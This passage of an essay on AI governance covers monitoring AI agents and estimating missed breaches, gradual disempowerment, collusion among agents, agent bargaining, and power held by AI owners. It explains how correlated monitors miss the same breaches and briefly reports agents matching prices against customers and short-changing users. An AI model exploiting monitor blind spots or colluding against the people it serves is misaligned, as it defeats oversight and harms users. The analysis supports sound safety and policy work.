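For rare disasters, it makes more sense to check every action that could cause one. If one action in 10 million is that dangerous, a billion agents would propose 10,000 such actions a day, which 200 reviewers could check before the agents carried them out. This works only for dangers that somebody has identified in advance.

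### Who checks the checkers

AI systems will do most of the checking, so people also need to know how many breaches those systems miss. People can estimate this by planting known breaches among the real ones. If a monitor misses six of 300 planted breaches, it probably misses about 2% of real breaches of that kind. But people can plant only the kinds of breach they already know about.

Two monitors can reveal more than one. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if one monitor finds *a* breaches, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the total is about

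*a* × *b* ÷ *m*

If one monitor finds 80 breaches, the other finds 60, and 48 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 92, so they missed about eight.

This estimate assumes that the monitors miss breaches independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the estimate will be too low, and that is when people most need it to be accurate. Suppose there are really 200 breaches, but both monitors run on the same model and neither can recognise 100 of them. They could still report the same figures, and people would conclude that eight breaches had escaped when the real number was 108.

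Adding more monitors that share a model doesn't help much either. If three monitors each miss 10% of breaches and are as similar as the copies of Claude Opus 5.5 in the Hanabi experiment, nearly 8% of breaches get past all three, compared with 0.1% if the monitors were independent. The 8% figure is only a rough guide, because it applies a result from a card game to monitoring. Copies might also be under the same bad influence as the agents they watch, as Anderson warned.

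So at least one checker should run on a different model, preferably from a different company, though even models from different companies share some errors. The chain of checkers also has to end with people. A few people can check a lot if AI investigators have to hand over evidence that is easy to verify. A person can read five suspicious messages in a minute, but could never have found them among 70,000. However, people can't easily verify that the investigator left nothing out. METR had this problem when it had AI agents do much of the reading after the Hugging Face incident.

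### Losing control without a revolt

All these safeguards could work and people might still lose control, according to an argument that Jan Kulveit and colleagues made in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can do what people do, that need disappears. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how the argument applies in three areas:

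1. In the economy, AI replaces human labour and then human decisions about production and investment.
2. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses.
3. In politics, AI runs a state that works efficiently but no longer depends on citizens taking part.

Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. For example, people without economic importance have less influence on the state, and a culture full of AI-made content may persuade them to accept this. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because each step is cheaper or more convenient than the alternative. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer that can buy robots to make hammers and agents to run the office, and reports researchers' fear that people will end up as mere "approvers".

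*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the final state as one in which people keep their votes and formal authority while real power has moved elsewhere. According to the paper, institutions reach this state by treating human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. In terms of the four kinds of control, people would still set rules and could, on paper, still replace the governing systems, but doing either would change nothing important.

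The most thorough criticism comes from a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. People would lose their wages, but some of them would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to those owners. If they did earn wages, competition between them could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any pay above that cost.

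An invented example shows the limits of this reply. Suppose a country's income is $100 billion. Of this, $60 billion is wages, shared equally by everyone, and $40 billion comes from capital, 90% of which belongs to 10% of the population. The other 90% of people then receive $58 billion. If AI eliminates wages and all $100 billion comes from capital, they receive $10 billion. Humanity as a whole still receives all the income, but most people have lost most of theirs. If the economy also grew tenfold, that majority would receive $100 billion, which is more than before but a tenth of the total.

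The notes accept this point about concentration but deny that the argument explains how *everyone* could lose power, including the presidents and chief executives who control the AI systems. If the AI is aligned (reliably pursues what its principals want), those people would have truthful advisers to warn them. They are also few enough to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that disempowerment of all people despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

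Defenders of the argument answer that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on shares can't recover from losing them the way a wage earner can recover from losing savings. Owners can also keep formal ownership but lose control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave Wilbin the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

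These examples support the argument less than they appear to. English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and an overthrow, which looks more like a revolt than a gradual loss of control. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, roughly as the critics predict human owners of capital will.

The two sides also disagree about culture. The critics expect people with money to decide which culture succeeds, because they are its customers, and to copy others who are visibly flourishing. Defenders reply that culture shapes what customers want. Even very rich people pick up ideas online that do them no good. However, if people prefer content that takes their side, a small amount of it could compete with a much larger amount of content that doesn't, as long as both are equally entertaining.

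Jedlička objects instead that, in the scenarios he examines, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and reversed course. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major conflict before such AI arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

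He is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. But resistance requires leverage. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. If the argument about work is correct, people will have much more power to resist early on than later. The critics' notes suggest leaving most of the problem until its details are clearer and powerful AI can help solve it. That is reasonable only if people will still have the leverage to act on what they learn.

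Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is, which would help show how far the process has gone. The override rate may fall because the recommendations have improved or because people have stopped thinking about them. Planting errors could show which, since people who still reject 95 of 100 bad recommendations are paying attention.

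People can rely on AI without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with language models, distinguishes it from deference. Following advice becomes disempowering when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really theirs. In their notes, the critics go further and argue that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. A client who follows a good lawyer's advice gets more of what she wants, but she can also read the contract, ask another lawyer and end the arrangement. The case for handing decisions to AI is much stronger while people keep those options.

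### Deals that leave people out

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any agreement between AI systems. Another worry is that agents with different owners will make deals that harm people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because people would be too slow, and too bad at verifying what such systems intend, to be useful partners.

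The economist Robin Hanson finds it implausible that AI systems would naturally unite in this way. They would work for rival owners, compete with one another, and be part of a society with property and law. If one company's agents planned a theft, another company's agents would have good reason to expose them.

Property rights can protect people even among much more capable agents, because the agents need those rights too. Suppose 20 groups of agents each control 4.5% of the world's wealth and people control the other 10%. If the agents seized everything people had and split it equally, each group would have 5%. But the seizure would show that property isn't safe. If the seizure gave each group more than a 10% chance of losing everything later, the groups would be worse off on average than if they had left people alone.

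That protection fails if agents can draw a clear line between people and themselves. European powers fought one another repeatedly in the age of empire but still divided up much of Africa and Asia. Their rules for dealing with one another gave little protection to the people who lived there. Hanson's side can reply that people build AI systems and employ them from the start, whereas the victims of those empires neither built nor employed them. The reply has some merit, but it only addresses how AI systems begin. AI systems may not keep serving people once they do all the work, hold all the expertise and outnumber people a hundred to one.

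How well the law protects people's property depends largely on who applies it. When people can inspect and replace the governing systems, theft from people is as punishable as any other theft, but legal title gives them very little protection if the agents that would profit from the theft also run the courts. This is one place where step six holds almost exactly as stated.

Agents don't need superintelligence to make smaller deals of this kind. Anthropic's agents have already matched prices at customers' expense and settled a dispute with a contest that left some users without what they had asked for. Owners could require a readable record of every concession their agents make, and regulators could pay a reward to the first party that reports a secret agreement. Rewards work less well if all the parties run on the same model, because if one copy is unlikely to report, the others may be too.

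### Bargaining through personal agents

Krier would replace much regulation with bargaining between agents, and sees this bargaining as a way to give people more control. Each person's agent would know their preferences and bargain for them within limits set by the law and the provider.

In one of his examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition to negotiate. Suppose the emissions would do $50 of harm to each resident, or $500,000 in total, and would be worth $300,000 to the factory. If campaigning costs each resident $100 worth of time, nobody will bother, and the factory may go ahead even though it gains less than the residents lose. If an agent can do the work for ten cents, the whole coalition costs $1,000. The coalition can demand $500,000, and the factory will drop the plan. A factory that stood to gain $800,000 would pay,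 and both sides would be better off.

The result assumes that the residents have a right to clean air. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it more than $300,000 to stop, or over $30 each, which some can't afford. Krier acknowledges that the starting rights affect who gets rich and therefore what people can afford to bid for. A poor farmer might sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash. Krier would start from existing law and let democratic governments change it, so they would still make the most important decision in his scheme, which is who has which rights.

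Another problem is that rich people may have better agents than poor people. Krier expects the cost of agents to fall until both have much the same ones, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could provide a basic agent, as they provide public defenders, or give people vouchers for computing time. He would subsidise agents most generously for voting, healthcare and legal rights, and not for minor disputes, such as those over lawn ornaments.

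The comparison with phones is weak, because a phone call works just as well if the other person has a better phone. In a negotiation, what one side gains from a better agent often comes from the other side, as it did in Anthropic's staff market. A free basic agent would greatly help someone who had none, but wouldn't make them equal to a company that can spend a thousand times as much on each negotiation. Vouchers, like equal budgets, would need to be combined with rules that leave less room for bargaining skill.

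Krier also relies on competition to keep agents loyal, since users can leave an agent that serves them badly. But users have to notice the bad service first, and Anthropic's staff mostly didn't. An agent that has spent years learning someone's preferences is also hard to replace unless its user can take that information to another agent. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* reports that Meta already offers a free assistant, Muse, that negotiates and buys things for its users, and describes a coming contest over whether households or firms keep the savings. The maker of a free assistant has to earn money some other way, and commissions from sellers would give it a reason to let its users pay more.

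Even perfectly loyal agents might not be enough. In the forum discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the people behind Kulveit's paper asks whether collective problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. His example is an arms race between neighbouring states. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats they can't take back. The weaker states might also refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would gradually strip them of power.

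Bargaining that takes little effort seems promising for noise, traffic and similar local matters, where the stakes are small and people can see the results. But one reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows that people mean what they say. For example, AI has made it so easy to write a tailored job application that employers can no longer tell who really wants the job. Krier excludes catastrophic risks such as engineered diseases from bargaining. He thinks the state has to forbid them because nobody should be able to buy permission for them.

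### Power in the hands of the owners

The governing systems could obey people perfectly and still be dangerous, if the people they obey are few. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who would control those who control the AI. He describes an extreme case that he considers unlikely but worth preparing for:

1. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals give AI companies special legal treatment.
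2. This advantage helps the companies buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics.
3. Because their technology matters for defence, the companies become part of the security state.
4. They can then punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off systems that it can't do without.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain that the centre of a network has leverage because a local manager in a dispute can withhold only their own assets, while headquarters can withhold access to the whole network. They warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. Whoever owned a monitor that every agent had to pass could exclude a competitor, a newspaper or an opposition party from every market at once.

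Human officials can refuse to take part in an abuse of power, and AI would remove that safeguard. Suppose an abuse needs 1,000 officials to cooperate, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only ten officials are needed, that chance rises to about 90%. Carvalho adds that rulers have had to look after their populations because they needed workers and soldiers. This is Kulveit's argument applied to a small elite instead of to AI.

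Some remedies for loss of control to AI increase the danger that someone will use AI to seize power. Training the governing system to obey its owner without question protects the owner from the system but leaves everyone else less protected from the owner. A single switch that can stop every agent is useful in an emergency, but it is also very valuable to anyone planning a coup.

Dividing the powers over the governing system can reduce both risks. Suppose any one of three independent bodies can halt the system for a day, but two must agree to change its rules. If each body has a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands, the chance that two or more do is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single body in charge of everything. However, there is a 27% chance that at least one body could abuse its power to halt the system, so halts should expire and repeating one should require a second vote.

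These figures assume that the three bodies are independent, which they would not be if one company supplied their AI advisers or one politician appointed all their heads. A government also has nobody above it to enforce its promises, a problem Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Krier would use public records and automated audits to make abuses harder to hide, but exposure helps only if courts, voters or officials can still act on it. Carvalho puts more emphasis on competition policy and changes to political institutions. Competition between governing systems would let owners and citizens switch to another, though they would still need a court above all the systems to handle harm that crosses platforms.
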